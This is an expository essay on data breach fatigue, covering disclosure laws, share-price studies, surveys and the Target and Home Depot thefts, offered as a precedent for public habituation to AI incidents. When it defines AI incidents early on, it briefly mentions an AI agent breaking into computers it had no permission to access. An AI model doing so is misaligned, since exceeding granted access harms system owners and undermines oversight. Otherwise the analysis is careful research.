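# Data breach fatigue as a precedent for getting used to AI incidents

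## Data breaches, AI incidents and what it means to get used to them

Data breach fatigue is the idea that people react less to news of a data breach because there have been so many. Security writers raised it within a few years of the first big public cases, and researchers have been trying since then to find out whether it holds for customers, newspapers and shareholders. The broader question of whether people stop reacting when the same kind of failure keeps happening now comes up about artificial intelligence too. AI failures are often in the news, and some of those who fear a larger disaster count on a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that might lead people to act in time. That hope is weak if each incident draws a smaller response than the one before. Data breaches provide two decades of records on roughly this problem. Studies disagree about whether reactions to breaches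 shrank at all, and whether breaches are a fair guide to AI depends on that and on the reasons for any decline.

### What a breach is and who pays for it

In a data breach, someone without authorisation sees or takes personal data that an organisation holds. A thief may copy a database of card numbers, or a clerk may post a patient's letter to the wrong address.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, complained in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the people in a company's database suffer the harm from a breach but have no control over, or even knowledge of, how the company protects them. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders like this an externality.

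Much of the harm from data breaches is nuisance. For *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023), Abramova and Böhme surveyed 104 customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, after their contact details leaked. The customers reported spam, scams and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), and a few had lost digital assets. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that helps victims, asked 1,040 consumers about breach notices for its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026). Of those who had received a notice, 88 percent reported at least one bad consequence, most often more spam or robocalls. This is weak evidence that the breaches caused the harm, since many people get more spam without any breach.

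Large financial losses do occur, but victims seldom bear most of them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, cite 2005 figures showing that identity thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim, while victims themselves lost an average of $422. Banks, card issuers and merchants absorbed most of the rest. Victims also have trouble knowing whom to blame. In one telephone survey cited in the same paper, 56 percent did not know how the theft had happened.

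### How the law made breaches public

Before 2003, a company that lost its customers' data could usually keep quiet about it. California's legislature ended that with *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), in force from July 1, 2003. Any state agency, and any business operating in California, must tell residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, which the law defines as a name together with a social security number, a driver's licence number or the means of getting into a financial account. The legislators were concerned about identity theft, because victims who act quickly can limit the damage. One clause helped turn big breaches into news by letting a firm with more than 500,000 people to notify skip the individual letters if it sends e-mails, posts a notice on its website and informs the major statewide media.

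Other states followed. According to *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, 45 of them had such a law by the end of 2009, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last to adopt one, in 2018. The duty depends on where the customer lives, so national firms had to send notices long before the last states acted. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that an organisation must report a breach to the data protection regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned when the risk to them is high. The GDPR's definition of a breach is broader and includes the accidental loss or destruction of data.

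Romanosky and colleagues summarize the purposes of the American laws in two slogans, "right to know" and "sunlight as a disinfectant". A person who knows about a breach can block a card or freeze a credit file, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to spend on security. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues list six purposes for the European rules, including helping customers switch to a competitor and helping regulators learn where the problems are, but they expect little from switching because customers can rarely judge whether the competitor is safer.

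Using data from 2002 to 2009, Romanosky and colleagues found that breach disclosure laws cut identity theft from breaches by 5.7 percent on average. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024), a preprint on the same laws, still treats whether they work as unsettled.

Both of the American purposes depend on people paying attention, because consumers must read a notice to act on it and a company is shamed only if the public hears about the breach. The legal scholar Fred Cate argued as early as 2005 that consumers who got too many notices might become desensitised. A few years later, Schneier thought this had already happened to the press. In February 2005, news broke that the data broker ChoicePoint had sold records on 145,000 people to criminals. It was a big story, and the company's shares fell sharply. LexisNexis then exposed data on 300,000 people and Citigroup lost data on 3.9 million,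 yet by Schneier's account the stories soon felt like "crying wolf" and stopped being news. His account is plausible and he was a close observer, but he gives no count of articles to support it.

The Identity Theft Resource Center found 158 publicly reported US breaches in 2005 and 443 in 2007, according to InformationWeek's *Record Number Of Data Breaches Reported In 2007*. The center counted a record 3,322 in 2025, and its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record Year* (2026) reports another 1,803 for the first half of 2026. The rate rose from one breach every two or three days in 2005 to about nine a day in 2025.

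These are counts of disclosures, and nobody knows how closely they follow the number of breaches that happen. A breach enters the statistics once a law forces the firm to disclose it, so every new law makes breaches appear to increase, as Romanosky and colleagues point out. In June 2004 the lawyer Dan Appelman, writing for the computing association USENIX, cited an estimate of nearly 100,000 security breaches a year. Even if many of those involved no personal data, 158 looks like a small fraction of the total. The totals also depend on the counting rules. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026), which draws on filings with government agencies, lists 4,080 breaches for 2025.

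Anyone testing for fatigue also has to decide whether repetition means the breaches an editor sees or the notices a customer gets. American firms issued about 1.37 billion notices to individuals in 2024. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025) estimates that this was roughly six for every adult. In 2025 the number of breaches reached a record high, but the number of notices fell by 79 percent because there were no giant breaches.

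An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and an AI agent breaking into computers it had no permission to access.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as breach counts, probably to a greater degree. They reflect not only the rate of harm but also how widely people use the systems, how late reports arrive and how interested the press is, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. For driverless cars, they could compare a public incident database with the reports that California requires. They used each source to judge which phase of a six-phase life cycle the incidents had reached, and the two assessments agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

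### Habituation, and two ways for a reaction to weaken

Psychologists use the word habituation for a response that weakens as the same stimulus repeats. Someone who moves next to a railway line starts at the first trains but hardly hears them after a few weeks. If a train then sounds its horn under the window, the person still jumps, and may notice the ordinary trains again for a while. This recovery after a new or stronger stimulus is part of the definition of habituation, and psychologists use it to tell habituation from tired muscles or dulled senses. That makes "fatigue" a slightly misleading name for habituation to data breaches.

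A reaction can also weaken as time passes after a single incident, which is easy to confuse with weakening through repetition. Suppose thieves copy card numbers from a chain of shops called Alder. In the week after the news, 100 of every 1,000 regular customers stay away; two months later, only 10 do. Three years after the Alder theft, thieves take the same sort of data from Birch, a similar chain with similar customers, and 60 of every 1,000 stay away in the first week.

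The drop from 100 to 10 is the reaction to a single breach fading over time. It would happen even if there had only ever been one breach, because people forget or still need to buy groceries. The drop from 100 to 60 is a decline in the first reaction from one breach to the next, and only this is breach fatigue. A newspaper that asks in May why nobody cares any more about a breach in March is describing fading. To show fatigue, someone has to measure the first reaction to at least two breaches and show that the breaches were comparable.

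### Why a reaction might shrink

If the drop from 100 to 60 is real, habituation would explain it. Birch's customers would have heard similar news before and would no longer be startled by it.

They may equally have learned from experience. Alder's customers expected financial ruin, but the bank refunded the fraudulent charges and sent new cards. If victims usually lose little, a smaller reaction to the next breach is more accurate, and calling it numbness would be odd.

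People who ignore breach notices may care as much as ever but see nothing useful to do. The Identity Theft Resource Center's 2025 survey found that breaches still caused anxiety (60 percent) and frustration (59 percent). But among those who took no action after a notice, 46 percent felt that nothing they did would help protect their data, as Checkbook reported in *Don't Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026). Researchers have studied this state of mind as resignation, in which people want control over a risk but believe that nothing they do will give it to them, so they look indifferent from the outside.

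The breaches themselves may have changed. When disclosure was rare, the breaches that came to light were probably the ones too large to hide. Once the laws made firms report small ones too, the average recorded breach could become milder, and the average reaction would fall even if people's attitudes stayed the same. The average reaction could also fall if early breaches struck shops that customers could easily leave and later ones struck hospitals and employers. Breach notices also now give people less to react to. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, nearly every organisation in 2020 explained how its breach had happened, but 70 percent of notices in 2025 contained no information about the attack.

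Finally, people have limited attention. With nine breaches a day plus all the other news, each breach gets a smaller share of it, even if total coverage of breaches goes up. Many of Birch's customers may never have heard about the breach.

All five would leave the same trace in a chart of reactions over time, so the chart alone cannot settle the matter. Other evidence could:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
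|---|---|
| Habituation | Reactions to comparable breaches shrink as earlier ones pile up, and recover after an unfamiliar kind of breach, even one that does no more harm |
| Learning that the harm is small | People expect smaller losses, and they are right; reactions stay strong for the kinds of breach that did cost people money |
| No useful action to take | Surveys show steady concern while action falls; action returns when a cheap remedy or an easy alternative appears |
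| Milder breaches or different firms | The decline disappears once researchers compare breaches of the same size, at the same sort of firm, with the same sort of data |
| Divided attention | Breaches on quiet news days draw the old reaction, and people who do hear of a breach respond as strongly as ever |

Habituation is hard to distinguish from learning. Edelman, a public relations firm that has an interest in companies worrying about their reputation, predicts that consumers who barely react to stolen card numbers will still react to stolen health or genetic data. That reaction would fit habituation, because the stimulus is new, but it would fit learning equally well, because nobody can cancel and replace a genome. A clean test needs a breach that is novel without being more harmful, and researchers can't arrange one.

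The explanations can also be true at the same time, and some people do nothing for reasons that none of them covers. For example, Checkbook reports that 36 percent ignored a breach notice because they thought it was a scam.

### Whose reaction, and how to measure it

Most of the research concerns customers, the press or investors, and a finding about one of these audiences says little about the others.

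Researchers study customers' reactions through surveys, which record what people say they felt, did or would do, and company records, which show what they did. The usual measures are spending, use of the service and churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period. Because customers come and go anyway, the better studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among customers whose data leaked with the change over the same months among customers whose data did not. Even then, a customer who stays may be content or may find it hard to leave. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues observe that moving alone to a safer social network is not much of an option if all your friends use another one. Employees are also unlikely to change jobs because a payroll file leaked.

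Researchers measure press attention by the number of articles, their prominence and how many days the coverage lasts. This shows what editors choose to print. It is only indirect evidence of how customers react, although customers can't react to an incident they never hear about.

The standard tool for measuring investors' reactions is the event study, which estimates how much of a share's movement around a date is due to that day's news. Its result is an abnormal return, the part of the share's return that market-wide movement does not explain. Investors are trying to guess what the breach will cost the company. If they expect customers to stay and fines to be low, a small fall in the share price may be a good forecast by people who were paying close attention. Edelman argues that regulators have become more eager to punish breaches. If so, a share price could fall further than it used to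 even while customers barely react.

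## 1997 to 2011: the first share-price studies and the smaller losses after 2001

Investors were the first group whose reaction to breaches researchers could measure with any precision. In the early 2000s there was no standard method for working out what a security failure cost a company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*. Researchers could use share prices instead, because they are public and change by the minute, and a shareholder who expects a breach to cost the company money has a reason to sell at once.

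### From a share price to the cost of a breach

An event study starts from how a share normally moves with the market. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, followed the usual procedure. For each firm they took the trading days from 100 to eight days before the news and fitted a line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The slope of the line, called beta, measures how strongly the share moves with the market. The intercept, alpha, is the share's return on a day when the market stands still. Together they predict what the share would have done on the day if there had been no news, and the abnormal return is whatever the prediction misses:

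abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Suppose a firm worth 20 billion dollars announces a breach, and its share has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. The market rises 0.5 percent that day, so the share should rise 0.6 percent, but it falls 1.0 percent. The abnormal return is −1.6 percent, or a loss of 320 million dollars. If the next day's abnormal return is +0.4 percent, the two add up to a cumulative abnormal return of −1.2 percent over the two days.

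The raw fall of 1.0 percent understates the damage here. If the market had dropped 2.0 percent that day, the share should have fallen 2.4 percent, so a fall of only 1.0 percent would have been better than expected. Acquisti (2006) raised the problem of market conditions in *Data leaks hit share prices hard*, a mailing-list reply to news of a study of six leaks, and also thought that six cases were too few for statistics.

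The number of cases matters because shares move by a percent or two on ordinary days for no identifiable reason. Researchers average the abnormal returns of many breached firms so that these movements largely cancel, then test whether the average is larger than chance would produce. Even with 79 breaches, the one-day average that Acquisti and colleagues calculated had a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With a dozen similar breaches, the error would be two to three times as large. Researchers also have to choose how many days to measure. A single day can miss news that came out after the market closed, but every extra day lets in events unrelated to the breach.

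### Large losses in the 1990s, small ones later

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied 43 security breaches that newspapers had reported between 1995 and 2000, using a three-day window around each report. Shares lost 1.9 percent on average, which was not statistically significant. In the 11 breaches where someone had accessed confidential data, the average loss was 5.4 percent and highly significant. That leaves an average loss of roughly 0.7 percent for the other 32, which was also not significant. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited the paper in its July 2023 rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents, according to the University of North Dakota's *Nistler CoBPA Faculty Research* (2023).

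Eleven cases is a very small sample, but another early study also found heavy losses after thefts of customer data. Garg, Curtis and Halper measured a fall of 9.0 percent over two days after four prominent thefts of credit card data, according to Tanimura and Wehrly's literature review in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*.

Most of the early samples contained few data breaches. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found a significant loss across 66 incidents, but 34 of them were defaced websites or denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until customers can't reach it. The paper gives no separate result for the cases that exposed personal data. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*,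 included viruses, power cuts and broken hardware among their 102 incidents at 60 companies. They found no significant loss in the 72 cases with enough share data, either overall or by type of breach, firm or period. A null result from such a mixed sample is weak evidence about how investors respond to stolen customer records.

Researchers could study data breaches alone once disclosure laws and the ChoicePoint scandal had made many more cases public. Acquisti and colleagues collected 79 breaches from 2000 to March 2006. The average share lost 0.41 percent on the day of the news and a little more the day after, but by the third day the cumulative loss was shrinking and no longer statistically significant. *Does Lost Data Matter?* (2006), a Shostack + Friends Blog post by someone who had heard the results presented that year, summarized them as roughly no harm to shareholders after a few days.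 This shows the effect of a single breach fading, not investors reacting less to breaches over time, so it isn't evidence of fatigue.

Gatzlaff and McCullough (2010), in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, found a significant loss across 77 breaches of customer or employee data between 2004 and 2006. The loss was greater for firms that were less forthcoming about the details and smaller for large firms. Tanimura and Wehrly did not publish their study until 2015, but its 152 cases come from the same period.

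The table lists the studies by the years their data cover.

| Study | Years | Incidents | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 1995–2000 | 11 that exposed confidential data | −5.4% over three days |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 1996–2001 | 66 of all kinds | −2.1% over two days |
| Kannan and colleagues | 1997–2003 | 72 of all kinds | no significant loss |
| Acquisti and colleagues | 2000–2006 | 79 data breaches | −0.58% over two days |
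| Tanimura and Wehrly | 2000–2007 | 152 data breaches | −0.23% at the first press report |

### The claim that investors had calmed down

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), three of the four researchers behind the 2003 paper, used a longer run of data to compare losses from breaches before and after September 11, 2001. Breaches had a significant effect on share prices over the whole period, but the effect was significantly smaller after that date. The table gives a rough idea of how large such a change might be, with losses of two to five percent in the late 1990s and around half a percent or less in the mid-2000s. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted different kinds of incident over different windows.

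Gordon and colleagues think that investors lowered their estimates of the costs of a breach as the press reported more and more breaches and the companies concerned did not seem to suffer devastating effects. They suggest that the estimates may have come down because firms had become better at repairing the damage and recovering from disasters, or because investors had come to believe that customers were less likely to take their business elsewhere.

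Yayla and Hu made a similar claim the same year in *The Impact of Information Security Events on the Stock Value of Firms* (2011). They found that recent events had less impact than earlier ones and suggested that investors "may have become less sensitive" to them. That wording is closer to habituation than anything in Gordon and colleagues' account. But Yayla and Hu also found that the size and duration of the losses varied between sub-samples, which made them doubt whether short windows measure the cost of a breach at all.

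Both of these papers cover security failures in general, not just data breaches. In both, share prices fell most after attacks that stopped a service from working. That is the reverse of the 2003 result, in which only the loss of confidential data mattered. Investors may have stopped worrying about stolen data in particular. Alternatively, the larger sample may have corrected a 2003 figure that was exaggerated because it came from only 11 cases, as often happens with striking results from small samples.

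### What else changed around 2001

September 2001 is a convenient date for dividing the data, but there is no obvious reason why a terrorist attack would make shareholders react less to hacking. If losses had been shrinking steadily over the whole period, any dividing date near the middle would also have larger losses before it and smaller ones after. So we can't tell from the comparison whether reactions dropped in 2001, had dropped a year earlier, or declined gradually throughout.

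The end of the dot-com boom is an obvious rival explanation. Technology shares peaked in March 2000 and had crashed well before the attacks, so only the earlier period includes the boom. During the boom, investors paid very high prices for young internet companies in the hope of future customers, and any hint that customers might stay away could wipe out much of that price. Two findings support this explanation. Yayla and Hu found that companies selling only online lost more after a breach than traditional firms. Binghamton University, Yayla's employer at the time, explained in an account of his research that an outage hurts a company like Amazon or eBay far more than one that does little business on the web. In data from 2004 to 2006, years after the boom, Gatzlaff and McCullough found larger losses at firms with a high market-to-book ratio. This ratio compares a company's share price with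 the accounting value of its assets, and it is high when investors expect a lot of growth. If growth expectations magnify the reaction, lowering them would shrink the average loss even if investors feared breaches as much as before.

Kannan and colleagues found larger losses during the dot-com years than afterwards, which agrees with a decline. However, they also report a negative bias in returns for the period after September 11. This may only reflect nervous investors after the attacks, but it points the opposite way from the smaller losses that Gordon and colleagues found after the same date. Together the two papers give some reason to think that reactions were stronger during the boom, but little reason to think that September 2001 mattered.

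Viruses, defacements and blocked websites fill the early samples, but the data breaches of the mid-2000s were mostly mundane. Of the 79 breaches that Acquisti and colleagues collected, hackers caused nine. Stolen computers and other hardware accounted for 18, lost data for 12 and poor security practices, such as faxing account details to a wrong number, for 24. Fifteen of the breaches date from the five years to 2004 and 51 from 2005 alone. Acquisti and colleagues attribute the jump to California's disclosure law, which they date to January 2005. The law had been in force since July 2003, so the publicity around ChoicePoint and other states' rush to pass laws probably caused much of the increase.

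Acquisti and colleagues could sort 62 of the breaches by the number of people affected. The average share in this group lost about 0.45 percent on the day. Without the 31 breaches that affected fewer than 100,000 people, the average loss rises to about 1.1 percent. Disclosure could therefore more than halve the average loss just by adding small breaches to the record.

### Looking for fatigue among data breaches alone

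Acquisti and colleagues also tested for fatigue directly, apparently the first to do so with share prices. They asked whether a "privacy fatigue" was emerging. Investors might get used to breaches, or they might grow angrier as companies failed to learn from each other's mistakes. Time had very little effect on abnormal returns. The trend line slopes slightly towards smaller losses, but it explains only about 2 percent of the variation.

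This test was weak. Four fifths of the breaches happened between January 2005 and March 2006, and share prices vary so much that the test could easily have missed a reaction that halved over those months. Gatzlaff and McCullough had three full years of data and found a more significant negative reaction in the most recent part of their sample, which is the opposite of fatigue. Since "more significant" can mean either a larger loss or one measured with more confidence, this is only modest evidence that reactions grew.

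Both samples are mostly or wholly from after 2001, so they don't contradict an earlier drop in losses, but they do make it harder to attribute that drop to repetition. Gatzlaff and McCullough cite a Privacy Rights Clearinghouse count of more than 440 breaches, exposing over 100 million records, between the ChoicePoint news in February 2005 and December 2006. If hearing about repeated breaches makes investors react less, their reaction should have weakened fastest in these years.

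### Whether the smaller losses were a mistake

If investors did react less after 2001, and the crash and the changing mix of breaches explain only part of the change, investors may also have grown numb or learned that breaches cost less than they had feared. Gordon and colleagues describe learning, because the investors in their account lower their estimate of what a breach costs after watching what happens to other companies.

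ChoicePoint's share price also recovered after its breach. It fell 18 percent in the following weeks, from $46.01 to $37.64, but was back at its old level a year after the news, so investors who sold in the panic and stayed out missed the recovery. The company later paid $15 million in penalties, compared with earnings of $143 million for 2005.

Tanimura and Wehrly tried to check the lesson against actual costs by comparing each firm's loss in market value with the direct costs of the breach, such as notification letters, lawyers, call centres and fines. A larger loss would mean that investors also expected damage to the firm's reputation, including lost customers. Tanimura and Wehrly found no such extra loss when customers' data leaked. They quote a survey in which 78 percent of customers said they would be unlikely to go on shopping at a store after a breach there, but investors evidently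 gave little weight to such surveys.

The results for employee data were different. Across 39 cases, share prices fell by an average of 0.55 percent, and direct costs explained less than half of that fall. This result may not be reliable, since Acquisti and colleagues had found a slight gain in their ten employee cases. But if investors had simply stopped paying attention to breaches, they should have reacted the same way to both kinds of data.

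The cost estimates are rough, however. Direct costs averaged 0.93 percent of market value, about four times the average fall in the share price, yet Tanimura and Wehrly treat the two as similar in size. If the figures were accurate, investors would have reacted too little, as we would expect if they had grown numb to breaches.

The cost surveys of the time give little support to the idea that firms had become better at recovering. The Ponemon Institute's *2011 Cost of Data Breach Study* (2012), produced with the security company Symantec, put the American cost per record at $194, down from $214, and credited firms with managing breaches better. But this fall came a decade after the supposed shift, and it was the first the institute had recorded, according to Dark Reading's *Data Breach Costs Drop*. The surveys began too late to show what happened around 2001, and they concern data breaches,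 so firms may still have got better at restoring a blocked website. For stolen data, the belief that customers would stay is the more plausible of the two reasons that Gordon and colleagues give.

Later share prices offer another way to tell numbness from learning. If investors underreact to a breach, the company's share price should drift down over the following months as lawsuits and lost sales appear in its accounts. If the small first reaction was about right, there should be no drift. Acquisti and colleagues found none in the ten trading days after the news, but lawsuits can take longer than that to appear. Morse, Raval and Wingender (2011), in *Market Price Effects of Data Security Breaches*, followed companies for longer and found that negative abnormal returns persisted for several years, with heavier losses where reasonable precautions would have prevented the breach.

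That is the best evidence from this period that investors took breaches too lightly, but small errors can distort measurements made over years. An error of 0.02 percentage points a day in the predicted return is negligible over a two-day window but adds up to about 10 percentage points over two years of trading. On balance, the early studies make it slightly more likely that investors learned than that they grew numb, but they leave open how much of the decline came from any change in investors.

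## 2013 to 2015: card thefts, fading attention and the name "breach fatigue"

Share prices show what investors expect customers to do. After two large thefts of card numbers, researchers and pollsters studied customers directly. Thieves stole 40 million card numbers from Target, an American chain of general stores, shortly before Christmas 2013, and 56 million from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, in 2014. The second theft was larger but seemed to attract less attention. By the end of 2014 the trade press was calling this weaker reaction "breach fatigue".

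### Target and Home Depot

The thefts at Target and Home Depot were unusually alike. In both, malicious software on the tills copied card details as customers paid. The software at Home Depot was reportedly a variant of the one used at Target, according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, by Hydari, Liang and Telang. News of the Home Depot theft broke on September 2, 2014, less than nine months after news of the one at Target.

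The breach appeared to hurt Target badly. Kapetansky (2014) pointed out in *Will data breaches scare away consumers?* that the company earned $234 million in the second quarter of 2014, down 62 percent from $611 million a year earlier, and that customer transactions fell by 1.3 percent. The chief information officer and the chief executive both left. The public relations agency Cognito recalls in *Data breach fatigue* that press coverage went on for months.

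Home Depot suffered less. When it warned investors on September 18 about the financial risks of the breach, it listed liabilities, lawsuits and repairs but not lost customers, and its sales kept growing that autumn. It changed chief executives, but it had announced the change in August, before the breach became public.

Both companies' shares fell by about 2 percent on the first day of the news, and by the end of 2014 both were worth more than before the breaches.

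The second theft was larger and did less damage, so apart from the share prices, this looks like a clear case of fatigue. One pair of breaches can't prove it, though, because the two cases differed in too many other ways. News of Target's breach came in the last days of Christmas shopping, when a general store has the most sales to lose, while Home Depot's came in September. Target's shoppers can easily buy toys, clothes and groceries elsewhere, but a Home Depot customer halfway through mending a roof may not want to look for another supplier.

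Target was also losing a great deal of money in Canada, where it had opened more than a hundred stores in 2013 and which it left in 2015. The Canadian losses came in the same quarters as the breach and probably helped to end the chief executive's career. The breach had cost Target $148 million by August 2014, according to *Many Americans Say They Will Avoid Breached Retailers, Study Shows* (Lemos, 2014). Even if all of that had fallen in the second quarter, it would account for only 39 percent of the $377 million drop in earnings. Some of the rest may be due to lost customers, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the earnings figures.

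*Data Breaches and Effective Crisis Communication* compares companies that hackers had attacked. It concludes that similar breaches harm some companies' reputations more than others', and that the harm is smaller when a company explains the incident in detail and gives customers thorough guidance.

A third retailer complicates the pattern. In 2007 TJX, the parent company of the clothing chain TJ Maxx, disclosed a breach of 90 million card accounts. Its sales barely moved that quarter and rose 9 percent in the next. Customers seemed indifferent in 2007, upset in 2013 and calm again in 2014. Three weeks after the Home Depot news, Kapetansky compared TJX with Target and suggested that shoppers might be getting more inclined to avoid a retailer that had lost their trust.

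### The surveys behind the name

Much of the early support for the phrase "breach fatigue" came from surveys by companies with something to sell. Dark Reading's *Breach Fatigue Sets In With Consumers* reported two of them. The lawyer Andrew Bolson discussed a third in *If Not All Data Breaches Are Created Equal*, and Lemos reported a fourth, which suggested otherwise.

| Survey, all 2014 | Who paid | Sample | Main result |
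|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, on people notified of a breach | Experian, which sells credit monitoring | 797 people, of whom 400 had experienced a breach in the past two years | 32 percent did nothing after a notice |
| Ponemon Institute, on shopping habits | RSA, which sells login security | 1,000 consumers, half of them breach victims | 14 percent said a breach would affect their shopping or banking |
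| Software Advice, on awareness | Software Advice, a subsidiary of the research firm Gartner | 4,000 consumers | 77 percent did not know of eBay's breach |
| CreditCards.com, on holiday shopping | CreditCards.com, a website about credit cards | 865 Americans, by phone | 45 percent would definitely or probably avoid a breached retailer |

None of these results shows how answers to the same question changed over the years. The RSA survey's 14 percent is evidence of fatigue only if the figure used to be higher, and the survey gives no earlier figure.

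Some other answers in the same survey fit better with people learning which risks are worth avoiding than with numbness. About 49 percent said they still shopped online but were using credit cards more and debit cards less. That is a sensible precaution, because debit card fraud takes money out of the customer's own account, while a customer can dispute a fraudulent credit card charge before paying it. People who had stopped caring about breaches would hardly bother to change cards.

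In the survey of notified people, only 18 percent took the steps that the notice recommended. Bolson calls this fatigue but puts much of the blame on the notices. Of those who had received one, 67 percent wished the company had explained the risks better. Respondents could also tell serious leaks from trivial ones. Social security numbers were among the data whose loss would cause the most stress and financial loss for 78 percent of them, but only 16 percent said the same of addresses. Others may have wanted to act but thought it wouldn't help, an explanation that researchers studied more closely in the following years.

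Only 6 percent of people whose data had leaked had also had their identity stolen, so ignoring a notice usually had no bad consequences. In July 2015, Nathaniel Popper argued in the New York Times article *Stolen Consumer Data Is a Smaller Problem Than It Seems* that breaches were harming consumers less than people feared, and that the harm was declining somewhat. A blogger at DataBreaches.net agreed that companies with products to sell had exaggerated the danger, but objected that Popper counted only financial losses and left out the time and distress of watching one's accounts for years.

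The Software Advice poll came closest to comparing one breach with the next. More people knew about the Target breach than about the Home Depot breach, although Home Depot's was larger and more recent. Daniel Humphries, who wrote up the poll, thought the public might have reached "peak breach". But by the time of the poll, Target's breach had been in the news for most of a year, and Home Depot's for less than three months. People who first heard about Target's breach months into the coverage still counted as aware, so the poll doesn't measure how many people noticed each breach when the news broke.

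The 45 percent in the CreditCards.com poll is more than three times the 14 percent in the RSA survey, although both polls date from the last months of 2014. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. The RSA figure is the share of people who said they cared enough about privacy for a breach to affect their behaviour, while CreditCards.com asked whether people would shop at a store during the coming holidays if they learned that hackers had breached it. Results from such different questions can't be used together to show a trend.

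Even a well-worded question about the future is a poor guide to what people will do. Answering doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the question leaves out the things that usually decide where people shop. Matt Schulz, an analyst at CreditCards.com itself, expected most people to carry on as before, because location, habit or a really good sale could make them forget about their data. Kapetansky quotes an information security professional who couldn't wait for the sale Home Depot would inevitably hold to win customers back, because there were things he needed.

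People also can't avoid a breached shop if they never hear about the breach, and most people in the Software Advice poll hadn't heard about eBay's. Others may intend to stop shopping there but have no convenient alternative. In the CreditCards.com poll, 56 percent of households earning less than $30,000 said they would avoid a breached store, compared with 31 percent of those earning $75,000 or more. Poorer households have more to fear from an emptied bank account, but they may also find it harder to shop elsewhere.

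### What Home Depot's customers did

If 45 percent of Home Depot's customers had stayed away, its sales would have collapsed. Hydari, Liang and Telang looked for a much smaller effect in purchase records. A large, unnamed American bank gave them its debit card transactions at 302 Home Depot stores in five states. The data cover the 20 weeks from June 30 to November 16, 2014, and news of the breach broke in the tenth week.

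These stores were hard to compare with anything. Comparing their sales before and after the news would not work, because home improvement sales normally change between summer and November. The breach affected every Home Depot store, so there were no unaffected branches to use. Stores belonging to Lowe's, the main competitor, were also unsuitable. If angry customers switched to Lowe's, its sales would go up, and the comparison would count each lost sale twice.

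Hydari and colleagues instead compared Home Depot stores by their distance from a Lowe's. In their sample, 188 stores had a Lowe's within three miles and 114 did not. They reasoned that an annoyed customer with a Lowe's nearby could easily switch, while one without would probably keep going to Home Depot, at least for the first few weeks. Using difference-in-differences, they subtracted the change in sales at the 114 stores from the change at the 188. If the breach had driven customers to the competition, the result should be negative.

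The estimated effect was close to zero, at 0.00 on the logarithm of weekly sales and 0.01 on the logarithm of weekly visits, where 0.01 is roughly 1 percent. Moving the dividing line to one, two, four, five or six miles made no significant difference, and neither did analyzing stores with high and low sales separately.

How much this rules out depends on the standard errors, which were 0.09 for sales and 0.03 for visits. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

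sales: 0.00 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or about −0.18 to +0.18

visits: 0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or about −0.05 to +0.07

The effect on sales could be anything from a 16 percent fall to a 19 percent rise, so the stores near a Lowe's could have lost a tenth of their sales relative to the others without the study detecting it. The estimate for visits is more precise, ranging from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 7 percent. That rules out a loss of customers on anything like the scale the CreditCards.com poll implied, but it doesn't rule out a fall of 1.3 percent, the drop in transactions that Kapetansky reported for Target. Home Depot's customers may therefore have reacted just as strongly as Target's, and the difference between the two breaches could be due entirely to Target's breach happening at Christmas and its losses in Canada.

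The data have other limits too. They come from the debit cards of one bank in part of the country, so a customer who switched to cash or a credit card would look like a lost customer. The subtraction removes this error if people near a Lowe's switched as often as everyone else, but it would also remove a real loss that was the same everywhere. If 3 percent of customers at every store put off a new kitchen because they no longer trusted the tills, Home Depot would lose those sales and the study would still estimate a loss of zero. The study measures how many customers went to a nearby competitor, which is only one way to react to a breach. Some later studies of spending at other companies could compare customers whose data leaked with customers whose data did not, but the Home Depot records did not allow that.

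Hydari and colleagues question whether disclosure laws work as intended. The laws are supposed to make companies fear losing customers, but the study found no such loss. They also note that the Target breach had apparently not prompted Home Depot to improve its defences against similar software. The visits data give this argument some support, but they don't show fatigue, because the study has no earlier breach for comparison. Home improvement customers might have reacted just as little in 2004.

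### Tweets about a single breach

The most direct claim to have observed breach fatigue in the public comes from Twitter. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen some of the personnel records it keeps for the federal government. More of the theft came to light over the next five weeks, and on July 9 the agency revealed that the thieves had taken background investigation files on 21.5 million people. The files included long forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their past addresses, foreign travel and relatives. The agency's director resigned the next day.

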